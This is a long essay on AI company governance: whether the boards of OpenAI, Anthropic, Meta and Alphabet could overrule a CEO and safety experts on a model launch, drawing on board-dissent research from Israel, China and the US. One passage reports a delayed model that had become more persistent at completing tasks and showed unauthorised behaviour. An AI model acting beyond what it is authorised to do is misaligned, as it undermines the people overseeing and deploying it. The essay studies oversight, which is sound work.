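The hard case, in which the experts agree with the CEO, is worse for the directors. In 2023 the directors began with allies inside the company, including the chief scientist, but lost them within three days. Directors who overrule both the CEO and the Safety Advisory Group would have no such allies even at the start. Employees who want to know whether the danger is real will ask the safety experts, who have already said it isn't. An outside test would therefore not only inform the board but also give staff a reason to believe the directors.

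Kolter testified that nobody pushed back on the two delays that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) formally requested, which is some evidence that narrow delays are tolerable. It also supports the view that staff and investors react differently to a delay than to a CEO's dismissal. But the CEO may have had doubts of his own and welcomed the requests, so the testimony is little evidence of what would happen with a delay he opposed.

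WilmerHale's criticisms also suggest that directors could reduce the reaction by questioning the experts before voting, giving the CEO a chance to answer, warning the largest partners and sending staff an explanation on the day. A board with a week before a launch could do all of this. It was harder in 2023, when the directors believed that any warning would let the CEO defeat them.

### OpenAI's directors today

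The OpenAI Foundation's directors choose their own successors, so neither investors nor employees can vote them out. This was also true in 2023, but the directors agreed to leave after concluding that the company might collapse if they stayed. Directors' formal job security does not protect the company from a mass resignation.

Unlike in 2023, directors who doubt a model can now use the SSC's power over its launch without removing the CEO. If an investor's lawyer told a director today that she had to give in to save the company, she could also point to OpenAI Group's certificate and the agreements with the attorneys general, which her predecessors did not have.

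The overlap between the two boards weakens directors' independence. Taylor chairs both the Foundation's board and OpenAI Group's, and Altman sat on both when the restructuring took effect in October 2025. O'Brien reported that Kolter was the only one of the SSC's four original members who was not also a director of OpenAI Group. Paul Christiano's appointment brings the number of members without a vote at OpenAI Group to two. If the other three have not changed, the committee has five members, and Kolter and Christiano need at least one OpenAI Group director to join them to block a launch.

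As a director of OpenAI Group, that third director may have approved the budget, the computing contracts and the sales plan that depend on the launch. As a member of the SSC, he would have to put all of that aside, perhaps in the same week. The overlap does have advantages, because he would know those plans in detail and could persuade his colleagues at OpenAI Group to accept the delay. But the Foundation is supposed to control the business from outside, and his seat on the OpenAI Group board makes him less independent of it.

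Directors' financial interests are a subtler problem. The OpenAI Foundation funds its charitable work through its significant stake in OpenAI Group, so a Foundation director who owns no shares may still worry that delaying a launch will leave less money for medical research. Some directors also have businesses that use OpenAI's models. Taylor co-founded Sierra, which builds customer-service agents partly on them, and D'Angelo's company Quora sells access to them through its app Poe. These ties do not prove that either man would vote for a launch, and both could step aside from particular decisions. But a director without such ties could more easily convince outsiders that he had considered only safety.

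D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman, stayed on the board through the settlement and now sits on the committee that can stop Altman's launches. The three directors who voted with him all left. A new director could reasonably take this as evidence that directors can keep their seats after voting against Altman, or as evidence that they usually lose them.

Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode told O'Brien in November 2025 that OpenAI's new commitments could matter a great deal if directors took them seriously, but "could just be the words on paper". Christiano's appointment is some reason to think directors will take them seriously. The Foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and said its governance is stronger with people who challenge prevailing assumptions. Dropping him for challenging those assumptions would embarrass the Foundation.

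### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic tries to solve the same problem by having outsiders choose most of its directors. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can elect and remove a majority of the board through a special share called Class T. The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported that there are supposed to be five trustees, with expertise in areas such as AI safety, national security and public policy.

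The trust has no direct power over a launch and, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, cannot dismiss the CEO, Dario Amodei. If the trustees thought a model was dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected or replace them with people who agreed. Replacing directors in the few days before a launch would be difficult, so the trust matters mainly because of the directors it elects in advance.

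According to loops, in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the board had seven seats in early October 2026:

| Who elected the director | Directors |
|---|---|
| The trust | Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan and one vacant seat |
| Common shareholders | Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei |
| Investors with voting preferred shares | Yasmin Razavi |

Hastings co-founded Netflix, Liddell worked in the Trump White House and Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis. Daniela Amodei is Anthropic's president and the CEO's sister. If all four of the trust's seats are filled, the directors it elected can overrule the CEO without anyone else's vote. With one seat empty, they had only three of six votes, not the majority the trust was entitled to elect, and would have needed Razavi or one of the Amodeis. A clause in the certificate let the CEO break ties,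 but that made little difference to an override, since a tied motion to reverse him would have failed anyway.

The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Narasimhan and Liddell are the current members of the board's safety and risk committee. Both hold the trust's seats on the board and neither works for Anthropic, so they are well placed to disagree with the CEO, though less so with his experts because neither is an AI researcher. Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic executive, sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq's rules would normally forbid this, but the trust's power, which was meant to make the board more independent, makes Anthropic a "controlled company" exempt from them.

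#### Who could overrule the trust

When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023, it called the arrangement an experiment. Most changes needed the trustees' agreement, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without them. Anthropic said the required share of votes would rise as the trust gained power, but did not publish the numbers. Zach Stein-Perlman, a writer on AI safety, argued in the 2024 post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that outsiders could not rule out that a few investors could abolish it.

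Anthropic's general counsel told *TIME* the same year that its two largest corporate investors, Amazon and Google, held no voting shares and so would not count towards a supermajority. This addressed the worry about those two companies, but the supermajority threshold remained secret. In October 2026 loops found nothing in Anthropic's certificate that let stockholders override the trust. Stockholders could convert the trust's share into ordinary stock only with the trust's own consent and supermajorities of several classes of shares. Any way around the trustees must therefore be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published.

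Just before its stock market listing, Anthropic issued a Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters to a company owned by its seven co-founders. The founders can therefore decide who fills the three seats that the trust does not. Anthropic described them in its filing, which The Standard quotes, as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* had reported in August that the extra voting power was meant to help protect them from outside shareholders.

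Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Anthropic has created Class E shares, which let employees vote on certain limited matters, and overruling the trust may be one of them. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's leaders and staff could overrule the trust with a legal vote. A similar coalition defeated OpenAI's board in 2023 with a threat to resign.

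Mowshowitz also complains that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and its recent appointees include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve. Trustees like these may well be harder to intimidate than AI researchers whose careers depend on the industry, but they would struggle to judge whether the directors they elect are asking the right questions about a model.

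Anthropic replies in its filing that the provisions for ending the trust's control "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose. The case for this flexibility is reasonable, because a permanent trust with bad trustees could do serious damage that nobody could correct. But Anthropic could publish the conditions for removing the trust without giving up any flexibility, and doing so would make the trustees and directors more credible to outsiders.

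The founders' power is at least divided. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so if they decide by majority, Amodei needs three of the others to agree with him. He also can't use the share to remove the trust's directors. If four of those directors voted to stop a launch, he would have no quick legal way to remove them.

### Founders' votes at Meta and Alphabet

Directors at Meta have no such protection. Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO, chairs the board and controls a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. The directors can legally outvote him on a launch, but he can replace them afterwards, so their vote is closer to strong advice than to a veto. They may still influence him in private, or resign in public if he ignores them, which would hurt the company.

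Alphabet, Google's parent, has similar shares, but its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the votes those shares carry. Both are directors, but neither is the CEO. If the founders did not object, Alphabet's board could therefore overrule the CEO, Sundar Pichai, on whether to launch a Google DeepMind model without fearing that he would replace the directors. If Page and Brin wanted the launch, the other directors would be almost as exposed to removal as Meta's.

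| Company | Who chooses most of the directors | Who could replace directors after an override |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Group | The Foundation's board | The Foundation's board, which has nearly the same members |
| Anthropic | The trust | The trust for its four seats, the founders for the other three |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, if they vote together | Page and Brin |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, the CEO whom the board had overruled |

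Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, likened Anthropic's shares to those of other founder-controlled companies. The comparison holds for public investors, who can't outvote the founders at any of them. It is weaker for directors, because Zuckerberg alone can replace a majority of Meta's board and Amodei can't do that at Anthropic.

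### Whether investors could push a board to order a release

So far, the pressure has come from people who want a launch the board would stop. Directors might also face pressure to order a launch that a cautious CEO is delaying. A stock market listing could increase that pressure, because shareholders would see a delay's effect on the share price every day.

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the company and some existing holders sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, for a record $81.3 billion. The first trade was about 34% above the $83 price. OpenAI has not listed yet, but it has filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of shares to the public, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential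 IPO*. In November, Greg Brockman said the company wanted to go public when the time felt right. Ryan expects that to happen in 2027, according to *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*.

Public shareholders cannot elect or remove Anthropic's directors against the wishes of the founders and the trust. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reported the company's warning that its structure makes it harder to remove directors by a stockholder vote. An investment fund that wanted a faster launch could complain or sell its shares, but it could not threaten to take over the board the way activist funds do at ordinary companies.

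The market can still influence directors through the company's finances. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, which is roughly 13 times its annualized revenue for the third quarter of 2026. Only about $70 billion of that is due within 12 months, and Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments even before the listing, so it can afford to hold a model for a few months. It could not meet its later commitments if it stopped releasing better models for years while competitors continued, so a long hold would put the board under much more pressure than a short one.

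A falling share price might influence directors more than lost sales. Suppose, for example, that a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 20%. At the third-quarter rate of sales, a month's delay would cost the company about $1.1 billion in revenue. If the delay made investors nervous and the shares fell by 5%, shareholders would lose about $75 billion on paper, based on the company's value of roughly $1.5 trillion at its offering price. Anthropic would lose no cash from the fall, but its employees would feel poorer, and so would a director paid partly in shares.

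Timing also matters. Lock-up agreements bar most of Anthropic's existing holders from selling all their shares for up to 180 days, until about the middle of May 2027. If the board delayed an important model that April, many employees would be waiting to sell, as OpenAI's were in November 2023. The pressure is milder than in 2023 because staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day and do not depend on a single deal. OpenAI's employees and investors are still waiting for the company to list, so its directors may find a long delay hardest to defend in the months before the listing.

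Large business partners are a separate source of pressure. Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion, and AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares at the time of the listing. Strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares, but several of these companies supply the chips and data centres that Anthropic needs. Microsoft showed in 2023 that a partner can influence a board without voting for any of its members.

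#### What the law on public benefit corporations allows

Delaware law protects directors of a public benefit corporation when they balance its purpose with the interests of its shareholders and the people it affects. The directors must be informed, have no conflict of interest, and not make a decision that no person of sound judgment would approve. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its board could hold back a profitable model, and the company warns investors in its filing that its purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less for this reason.

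The same freedom lets Anthropic's directors order a release. They could decide that the model's benefits to patients and shareholders outweighed a small risk, even if Amodei and his experts disagreed. OpenAI's directors have less discretion, because on safety and security questions they may consider only the mission. A court would rarely overturn either board's decision if the directors had read the evidence and written down their reasons.

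A listing makes it easier for shareholders to take such a decision to court. At a private public benefit corporation, shareholders need at least 2% of the shares to sue over how directors balanced these interests. At a listed one, they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price, 2% of the shares outstanding would have been worth about $22 billion, while $2 million would have bought about 24,100 shares. Thousands of investors can therefore sue over a delayed launch, or over a reckless one that destroys the value of their shares. Most would probably lose, but directors dislike being sued even when they win.

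#### Why a cautious CEO would be hard to overrule

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment, and not to bend to business or political pressure, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This made it more awkward for the board to force a launch over his objection a few months later, because directors would have to explain why he had been wrong to make that promise. However, Mowshowitz reads the filing as showing that the company is much less willing to make sacrifices for safety. He notes that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, and that it claims it would lose to rivals if it failed to use AI to speed up its own research. Directors could therefore cite the filing to support a launch or Amodei's promise to support a delay.

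Loyalty to the CEO helped defeat OpenAI's directors in 2023, and it would also protect a cautious CEO. If the CEO and the safety experts refused to release a model, many employees would support them, and some might refuse to work on the launch. Investors and partners would mostly side with the board, but they can't deploy a model themselves. The directors would need executives and engineers willing to release the model, and might have to dismiss the CEO to find them.

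A board that badly wanted the launch would therefore be more likely to press the CEO in private until he changed his mind than to overrule him. The decision would then formally be his. At Meta even that pressure would be weak, because no one else has enough votes to threaten Zuckerberg's job. At Anthropic, investors would have to persuade directors they did not elect, most of whom were chosen by trustees who own no shares.

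## How often boards in other companies overrule managers

OpenAI's directors have dismissed their CEO once, and a committee of directors has twice formally asked for a launch to be delayed. These are too few cases to show how readily directors contradict a CEO. Boards of older companies have voted on far more proposals, but they meet in private, and few companies publish how their directors voted. Researchers have counted disagreements mainly from confidential board minutes in Israel and from dissenting votes that Chinese companies must publish.

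### Minutes from eleven Israeli companies

The most detailed evidence of what happens in board meetings comes from *What do Boards Really Do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011), a working paper that became a journal article in 2013. It uses complete, uncensored minutes from eleven Israeli companies, nine wholly owned by the government and two about half owned by it. The minutes cover one year per company between 2007 and 2009 and record what each person said in 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. Schwartz-Ziv coded all 2,459 items by hand, noting whether the board made a decision or only heard an update, whether it followed the CEO's proposal, and whether it asked for more information.

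The boards refused some or all of what the CEO wanted in 2.5% of decisions. They voted against management in 0.9% and went only partly along with it in 1.5% (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding). The working paper's abstract gives the rate of disagreement with the CEO as 3.3%, but in the body of the paper that figure is the share of votes that were not unanimous. The refusal rate was only 1% on business matters, compared with 4.5% on personnel and benefits. Directors may feel more confident about pay than about the business. A model launch is an unusually technical business matter, so 1% is probably the better guide.

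Directors used milder methods more often than they voted against the CEO. They asked for further information or an update on 8% of issues, ranging from 1% at one company to 21% at another. They took an initiative on 8.1% of issues, which could mean changing a detail of the proposal or working out a new policy themselves. In 63% of meetings, directors did at least one of these things or voted against the CEO.

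A board can delay a CEO's plan by asking for more information. At two of the companies, the CEO asked the board to approve an expensive early retirement plan. One CEO gave a total cost without explaining what it included, and the board approved the plan almost at once. The other gave detailed figures, but his directors also wanted to know which employees would qualify and whom the company would hire instead. They approved the plan at the next meeting, once they had the answers. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach would code that vote as agreement with the CEO, even though the directors had delayed his plan. The delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) requested may have been of this kind.

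The vote can also hide a disagreement that the CEO won. At two companies, directors thought the proposed annual budget was much too large. One board made the CEO write a smaller one. At the other, the CEO said he considered the board's interference close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved his budget.

Some important decisions never reached a vote. After one company lost a major strategic partner, its CEO kept the board informed of his negotiations for a new one, made the choice himself and told the directors afterwards. They voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later. OpenAI's CEO is in a similar position on releases under the Preparedness Framework.

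In 99% of decisions, boards also had only a single proposal to accept or reject. In one exception, company insiders and outside parties disagreed about assumptions that would greatly affect the financial reports, and asked the board to pick between two sets. The directors told them to agree among themselves, and chose only after several months, when they had no other option. An AI company's directors might be just as reluctant to choose between two groups of safety experts, so evidence that the experts disagree would not necessarily make an override more likely.

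Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach acknowledge that their sample covers few companies in one small country, and that the minutes omit what directors and CEOs said to each other elsewhere. Government ministers appointed the directors, who earned between $185 and $350 per meeting and had no financial stake in the company. The researchers expect directors with more money at stake to be more active. They also point out that directors of large listed companies, mostly American, have described in interviews the same reluctance to confront a CEO.

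### China's public record of dissent

Since December 2004, the stock exchanges in Shanghai and Shenzhen have required listed companies to disclose how many directors voted for and against each proposal when a board meets on a material business decision. If a director dissents, the company must also publish the director's name and reasons. The national securities regulator separately requires companies to list every dissent by an independent director in their annual reports. Researchers count abstentions as dissent because directors use them to object publicly.

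*Risk Perceptions, Board Networks, and Directors' Monitoring* (2022) has the largest count of dissents by independent directors. Ding, Lin and colleagues used software to search the reports of 3,728 companies from 2004 to 2019, then read the flagged passages themselves. At least one independent director dissented on 2,394 of 878,193 proposals, or 0.27%. In a given year, 2.65% of companies had a dissent, and 14.5% had at least one over the whole period. These figures describe boards under earlier rules, because the regulator issued new rules on independent directors in August 2023 (Mondo Visione, *Shenzhen Stock Exchange Earnestly Implements The Opinions On The Reform*, 2023).

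| What researchers counted | Where | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Board refuses the CEO's proposal, wholly or partly | Israel | 2.5% of decisions |
| Vote is not unanimous | Israel | 3.3% of decisions |
| Board asks for more information | Israel | 8% of issues |
| Independent director dissents | China | 0.27% of proposals |
| Independent director dissents at least once in a meeting | China | 0.51% of meetings |

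Dissent should be more common than refusal by a whole board, since it takes only one director. Publicity probably explains part of the difference in dissent between Israel and China. A director who voted no in either country upset the people in the room, but in China the dissent was also published, which warned investors. Khanna and Ma (2013), in *Independent Directors’ Dissent on Boards*, conjecture that China gives a lower bound for dissent, because boards that must publish a disagreement will work harder to settle it first. Ding and colleagues likewise presume that many more directors objected in private and then voted yes. But the two samples also differ in ownership, culture and the kinds of decision put to a vote, so the gap does not measure the effect of publicity alone.

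A dissenting vote seldom changed the decision. Jiang, Wan and Zhao, in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (2016), studied 859 proposals that drew dissent between 2004 and 2012, and 92% of them passed anyway. About 70 failed in nine years, across what must have been roughly 100,000 board meetings. In most cases only one director objected. A typical board had nine directors, three of them independent, so the independent directors could not have blocked a proposal even if all three had voted together. Independent directors at OpenAI and Anthropic are better placed to block one because they outnumber the executives on their boards.

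In China, directors' dissent had its effect through outsiders. Jiang and colleagues found that press coverage of the company jumped on the day the dissent was disclosed, and that its shares fell by 2.0% to 2.6% relative to the market around that time. Over the following year, its new bank loans declined compared with those of similar companies. The regulator almost always opened an investigation. A lone director could therefore cause management serious trouble even when she lost the vote. An AI company's director who loses a vote on a launch has no comparable way to put pressure on management, because neither the framework nor the SSC's agreements with the attorneys general require the company to announce that she objected.

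The disputes also concerned subjects quite different from model safety. Nearly a third were about investments, mergers and restructuring. Others were about deals with related companies, accounting, and the appointment or removal of executives and directors. Many of these proposals risked moving money from small shareholders to the people who controlled the company. A director with ordinary business experience can spot that kind of problem without contradicting a technical expert.

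### Who dissents

Jiang and colleagues compared directors who voted differently on the same proposal, which rules out explanations based on the company or the proposal. Directors dissented more if they were younger, had more press coverage or sat on more other boards. The odds of dissenting were about a fifth lower for directors in their first three-year term, who still needed management's support for a second, than for colleagues in their second and last term. Directors were also less likely to dissent if they had social ties to the company's leaders, such as having worked for the same employer or come from the same city.

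Dissent also varied by profession. Lawyers' odds of dissenting were nearly twice those of directors from miscellaneous other backgrounds, and chairs and chief executives of other companies were the least likely to dissent. Jiang and colleagues suggest that lawyers are more aware of their legal liability and that fellow executives sympathise with management. Anthropic's safety and risk committee includes a serving chief executive, Vas Narasimhan of Novartis, while OpenAI's SSC includes a lawyer, Nicole Seligman. But these are averages, and individual directors may act differently. Adam D'Angelo, for example, was running a company when he voted to dismiss Sam Altman.

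Ma and Khanna (2013), who also studied Chinese companies, give the clearest evidence that directors feel they owe something to whoever appointed them. They found that 27% of dissent came in the last 60 days before either the director or the board's chair left, although those periods made up only 4% of an average director's tenure. Dissent was about nine times as common per day in those periods as at other times. Even then, directors mostly gave mild reasons and avoided criticising management openly. In their published article, *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (2015), they add that dissent was more likely once the chair who had appointed the director was gone. They conclude that independent directors generally defer to the people who appointed them, in return for the job.

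If the same holds at AI companies, who chose a director and who can renew her seat matter more than whether she is formally independent. Anthropic's trustees elect most of its board, so those directors should feel indebted to the trustees rather than to Dario Amodei. At OpenAI, directors who expect to stay for years have more to lose by opposing Altman than directors who are about to leave. That would be bad for model safety, because a dangerous launch could come well before any director is due to leave.

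In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) measured what share of a US company's directors had joined after the CEO took office. When that share was higher, the CEO's job depended less on the company's performance, and the CEO earned more. The share of directors who were independent and had joined before the CEO took office predicted close monitoring better than the usual count of independent directors did.

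On this measure, the boards of AI companies look weak. Amodei has led Anthropic since it was founded, so all its outside directors joined after him. D'Angelo is the only OpenAI director other than Altman who served on the board that dismissed Altman. But Coles and colleagues treated appointment after the CEO took office as a sign that the CEO had influenced the choice. If trustees choose the directors, or departing directors bargain over their successors as OpenAI's did in 2023, a late appointment is weaker evidence that a director is loyal to the CEO.

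### What happens to directors who object

Studies differ on how dissent affects a director's career. Jiang and colleagues found that 10.7% of dissenters left the board before their term ended, compared with 7.1% of other directors, and that dissenters were less likely to win a second term (44.6% against 55.6%). Over the next three years, though, dissenters gained an average of 0.15 more seats at other companies than colleagues who had voted yes. Companies that want to show they are well governed may look for directors known for standing up to management.

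Ma and Khanna found nearly the opposite. In their sample, dissenters were more likely to stop being directors altogether, which cost them an estimated 10% or more of their annual income. *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* also reports that vigilant directors in China lost directorships and gained no long-run reward. The samples partly explain the difference. Jiang and colleagues say that Ma and Khanna studied joint opinions that a company's independent directors had to issue, while their own study used individual votes, which let them compare a dissenter with colleagues on the same board. Jiang and colleagues' method is better suited to isolating the effect of a single director's vote. Even so, the studies together don't show that the market reliably rewards directors who object.

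Jiang and colleagues found that early departures rose significantly only among younger and less prominent dissenters, and that only dissenters with little press coverage or no other board seats gained new board seats. This may be their most useful finding for AI companies, because it suggests that blocking a launch would do little to harm or help the career of a retired general or a co-founder of Netflix.

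#### The threat of a penalty

Chinese directors also have a legal reason to dissent. Company law there holds them responsible for what the board approves unless there is clear evidence that they dissented. Jiang and colleagues estimated that, among independent directors of companies the regulator had punished, dissent cut the chance of a personal penalty from about 44% to 31%.

Ding and colleagues tested whether the fear of such penalties changes how directors vote. They studied directors who had no connection to an offence but had served on a board with someone the regulator later fined or banned for it. After the penalty, these directors became about twice as likely to dissent as directors without such a contact, though dissent remained rare. The effect lasted for years. Both groups faced the same law but differed in how vividly they felt the risk. The version since published in *Management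 Science*, *Directors’ Incentives from Potential Penalties*, reports the same pattern.

Heavier penalties can also drive careful directors away. In *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice*, Yang studied a new Chinese securities law that sharply raised the fines for failing to detect false accounts. More directors resigned, particularly those with more reputation to lose and those at companies whose accounts were more likely to be misleading. Many had first dissented on a proposal about financial reporting, so a company could lose the directors who were asking the best questions.

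Directors of US AI companies face a much weaker threat of penalties, because Delaware courts require proof of bad faith. Fear of a penalty is therefore unlikely to make a director oppose both the CEO and the experts.

### Disputes that end in a resignation

American companies don't publish directors' votes, so researchers there have mostly had to study disputes that end with somebody leaving. Agrawal and Chen (2017), in *Boardroom Brawls*, collected disputes involving directors that were revealed in company filings. A sample like this can show what directors fight about, but not how often they win, because there may be nothing to file if a director persuades her colleagues, or loses and stays.

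Directors may also leave without giving the real reason. In *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015) studied independent directors who left unexpectedly. Their companies later performed worse and were more likely to correct their published accounts or be sued by shareholders. Some of these directors presumably saw trouble coming and left, which protects a director's reputation but leaves the board with one fewer person who understood the problem.

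CEOs also leave quietly. During the year that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied, four of the eleven Israeli companies replaced or were replacing their CEO, and boards had forced out at least two of the four. In one case the company's operating figures had worsened so much that the CEO stopped reporting them to the board. Directors told him several times that he was not the right person, and he found a job elsewhere. The company announced only that he had accepted a new position, and thanked him.

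### Whether outside directors and risk committees help

The studies so far count disagreements, which are not valuable in themselves. A board that often overruled a good CEO would do harm. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) examines whether adding outside directors improves a company's results. Companies usually choose their own directors, so a simple comparison would confuse the effect of the board with the reasons for choosing it. The paper therefore studies US companies that new rules forced to add outside directors in the early 2000s.

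"When Are Outside Directors Effective?" found that the effect of adding outside directors depended on how hard it was for an outsider to learn about the business. The study measured this partly by how many stock analysts followed the company and how accurately they forecast its profits. Performance improved when outsiders joined companies that were easy to learn about, and got worse when they joined companies that were hard to learn about. This fits the theory that an uninformed board can contribute little by intervening.

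An unreleased AI model must be about as hard for an outsider to assess as anything a company makes. The result therefore suggests that more outside directors would make an AI company perform worse on the measures Duchin and colleagues used, profits and share prices. Those measures do not include harm to people outside the company, so a board that stopped a dangerous model might look like a failure. The result is still a good reason to spend money on informing directors before adding more of them, since a staff for the SSC or an independent test would make it easier for them to learn about a model.

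The nearest parallel to a safety organisation inside a company is risk management at a bank. Traders and lenders take risks for profit, while a chief risk officer and a board committee are supposed to keep those risks within limits. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored large US bank holding companies on how strong and independent this function was. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive whose pay was high relative to the CEO's, and if its board's risk committee had experienced members and met often.

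Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses during it, and their shares performed better. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score in one year was followed by a lower risk of extreme losses in the next. This is the most encouraging evidence for the board committees that AI companies promised in the White House accord, because it links the standing of risk staff and their committee to how banks fared in a real crisis.

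It is less clear that the committees caused the difference. A cautious bank might both pay its risk officer well and avoid risky loans, and although Ellul and Yerramilli tried to account for this, no statistical method can remove the doubt completely. Their index also combines the committee with the chief risk officer, so it does not show what a committee could achieve over the objections of both the CEO and the risk staff, which is the hard case at an AI company. Bank losses also fall on the bank first, which gives its shareholders a reason to want strong controls. Shareholders may not have that reason when the harm falls on people outside the company.

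### Applying the rates to a model release

An AI company's board could be as assertive as the boards in this sample and still never have overruled its CEO. Suppose the company makes 20 significant release decisions a year (an invented figure) and its directors would reverse 1% of them, the rate at which the Israeli boards refused business proposals. They would then overrule the CEO about once every five years, with a 55% chance of no override in any given three-year period. At a rate of 2.5%, they would overrule the CEO about once every two years, with a 22% chance of no override in three years.

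Boards may overrule managers more or less often than these figures suggest. Votes don't show when a CEO withdrew or rewrote a proposal after sounding out the directors, so boards influence more decisions than they formally refuse. But the Israeli and Chinese boards were voting on matters that management had brought to them. A survey of 204 Chinese companies, cited by Jiang and colleagues, found that chairs put 88% of proposals on the agenda and that managers and large shareholders put forward the rest. Under Appendix B of OpenAI's framework, the directors would have to raise the matter themselves, often within a few days. The SSC's approval right removes this difficulty if launches actually wait for the committee.

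None of these researchers recorded whether a company's specialists agreed with the CEO. Most proposals probably had the support of the staff who prepared them, so boards that refused may often have overruled both the CEO and those staff. But a finance department that helps write a budget doesn't have a safety advisory group's job of looking for danger, and directors can reject a budget without expertise in biology or computer security.

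Cases where a board overruled managers in order to go ahead with something are even harder to find in this research, because a vote against a proposal can only block it. The closest equivalent is what Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach call a major initiative, where directors took an active part in deciding what the company should do, which happened on 3.4% of issues. Their example is a board that spent two meetings working out which employees should get a company car.

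## How outsiders could learn of an override

AI companies publish neither board minutes nor directors' votes. To learn whether directors overruled a CEO, outsiders have to rely on what the company chooses to announce, what it must file by law, or what insiders reveal. Most of these sources show the effect of a decision, such as a late launch, but not who made the decision.

### What a delayed launch reveals

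In September 2026 OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. *The Wall Street Journal* first reported the delay, and OpenAI confirmed it on September 28. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) says the company acted because its own researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour.

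OpenAI's statement doesn't show whether the board overruled Sam Altman. He appears to have followed his experts, which would have left the board nothing to reverse, but OpenAI could have issued the same statement if he had approved the launch and the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had then withheld its consent. Jain's description of the model would have been true in either case. OpenAI mentioned the hold again in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, but didn't say who had decided on it.

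Outsiders would find it harder to notice a board forcing a launch on a reluctant CEO than a board forcing a delay, because the launch would look like any other, while a delay at least prompts questions.

### What companies promise to publish

In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to publish, for each major deployment, the scope of its tests, the results in each risk category, "our reasoning for the deployment decision", and any other context that was decisive in that decision. It may redact or summarise this material to protect safety or intellectual property.

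This promise applies only when OpenAI deploys something. If the board ordered a launch over the CEO's objection, OpenAI should mention the order, since it would be decisive context on any natural reading. If the board stopped a launch, the promise would not require OpenAI to say so. When OpenAI eventually released the model, it would have to tell the public why it was releasing it, but would not have to explain the delay.

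Employees can see slightly more than outsiders, because the framework allows them to request a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive information. An engineer who read that the group had found the safeguards sufficient, and then saw the launch delayed by a month, might guess that someone had overridden the group, but she could not tell whether it was the CEO or the board.

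Appendix B, which gives the board its right to reverse decisions, does not commit OpenAI to telling anyone when the board does so. Elsewhere, the framework requires OpenAI to say so publicly if it relaxes its safeguards because a competitor has released a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI could add a similar requirement for board reversals.

OpenAI also promises in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to publish material changes to the framework, with the reasons for them, within 30 days. The public would therefore learn fairly quickly about a new rule for making decisions, but might never learn that directors had reversed a particular decision.

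No other AI company appears to have promised to report board reversals either. Stelling and colleagues compared twelve companies' frameworks, nine of which say almost nothing about a board risk committee. Those nine companies are therefore unlikely to have promised to publish such a committee's decisions.

Directors have disclosed no more than the documents do. In an interview published in November 2025, O'Brien asked Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, whether his committee had ever had to halt a release or require changes to one. Kolter declined to answer because the committee's proceedings are confidential.

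That is a conventional reason, and there is a good argument for it. If Kolter said "no" whenever the answer was no, reporters could treat his next refusal to answer as a "yes" and might soon work out which model was involved. Refusing every time prevents this. But a board normally keeps its discussions confidential so that directors can speak freely, and the committee could have published a yearly count of halted releases without revealing what any director said.

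### Disclosure duties in AI law

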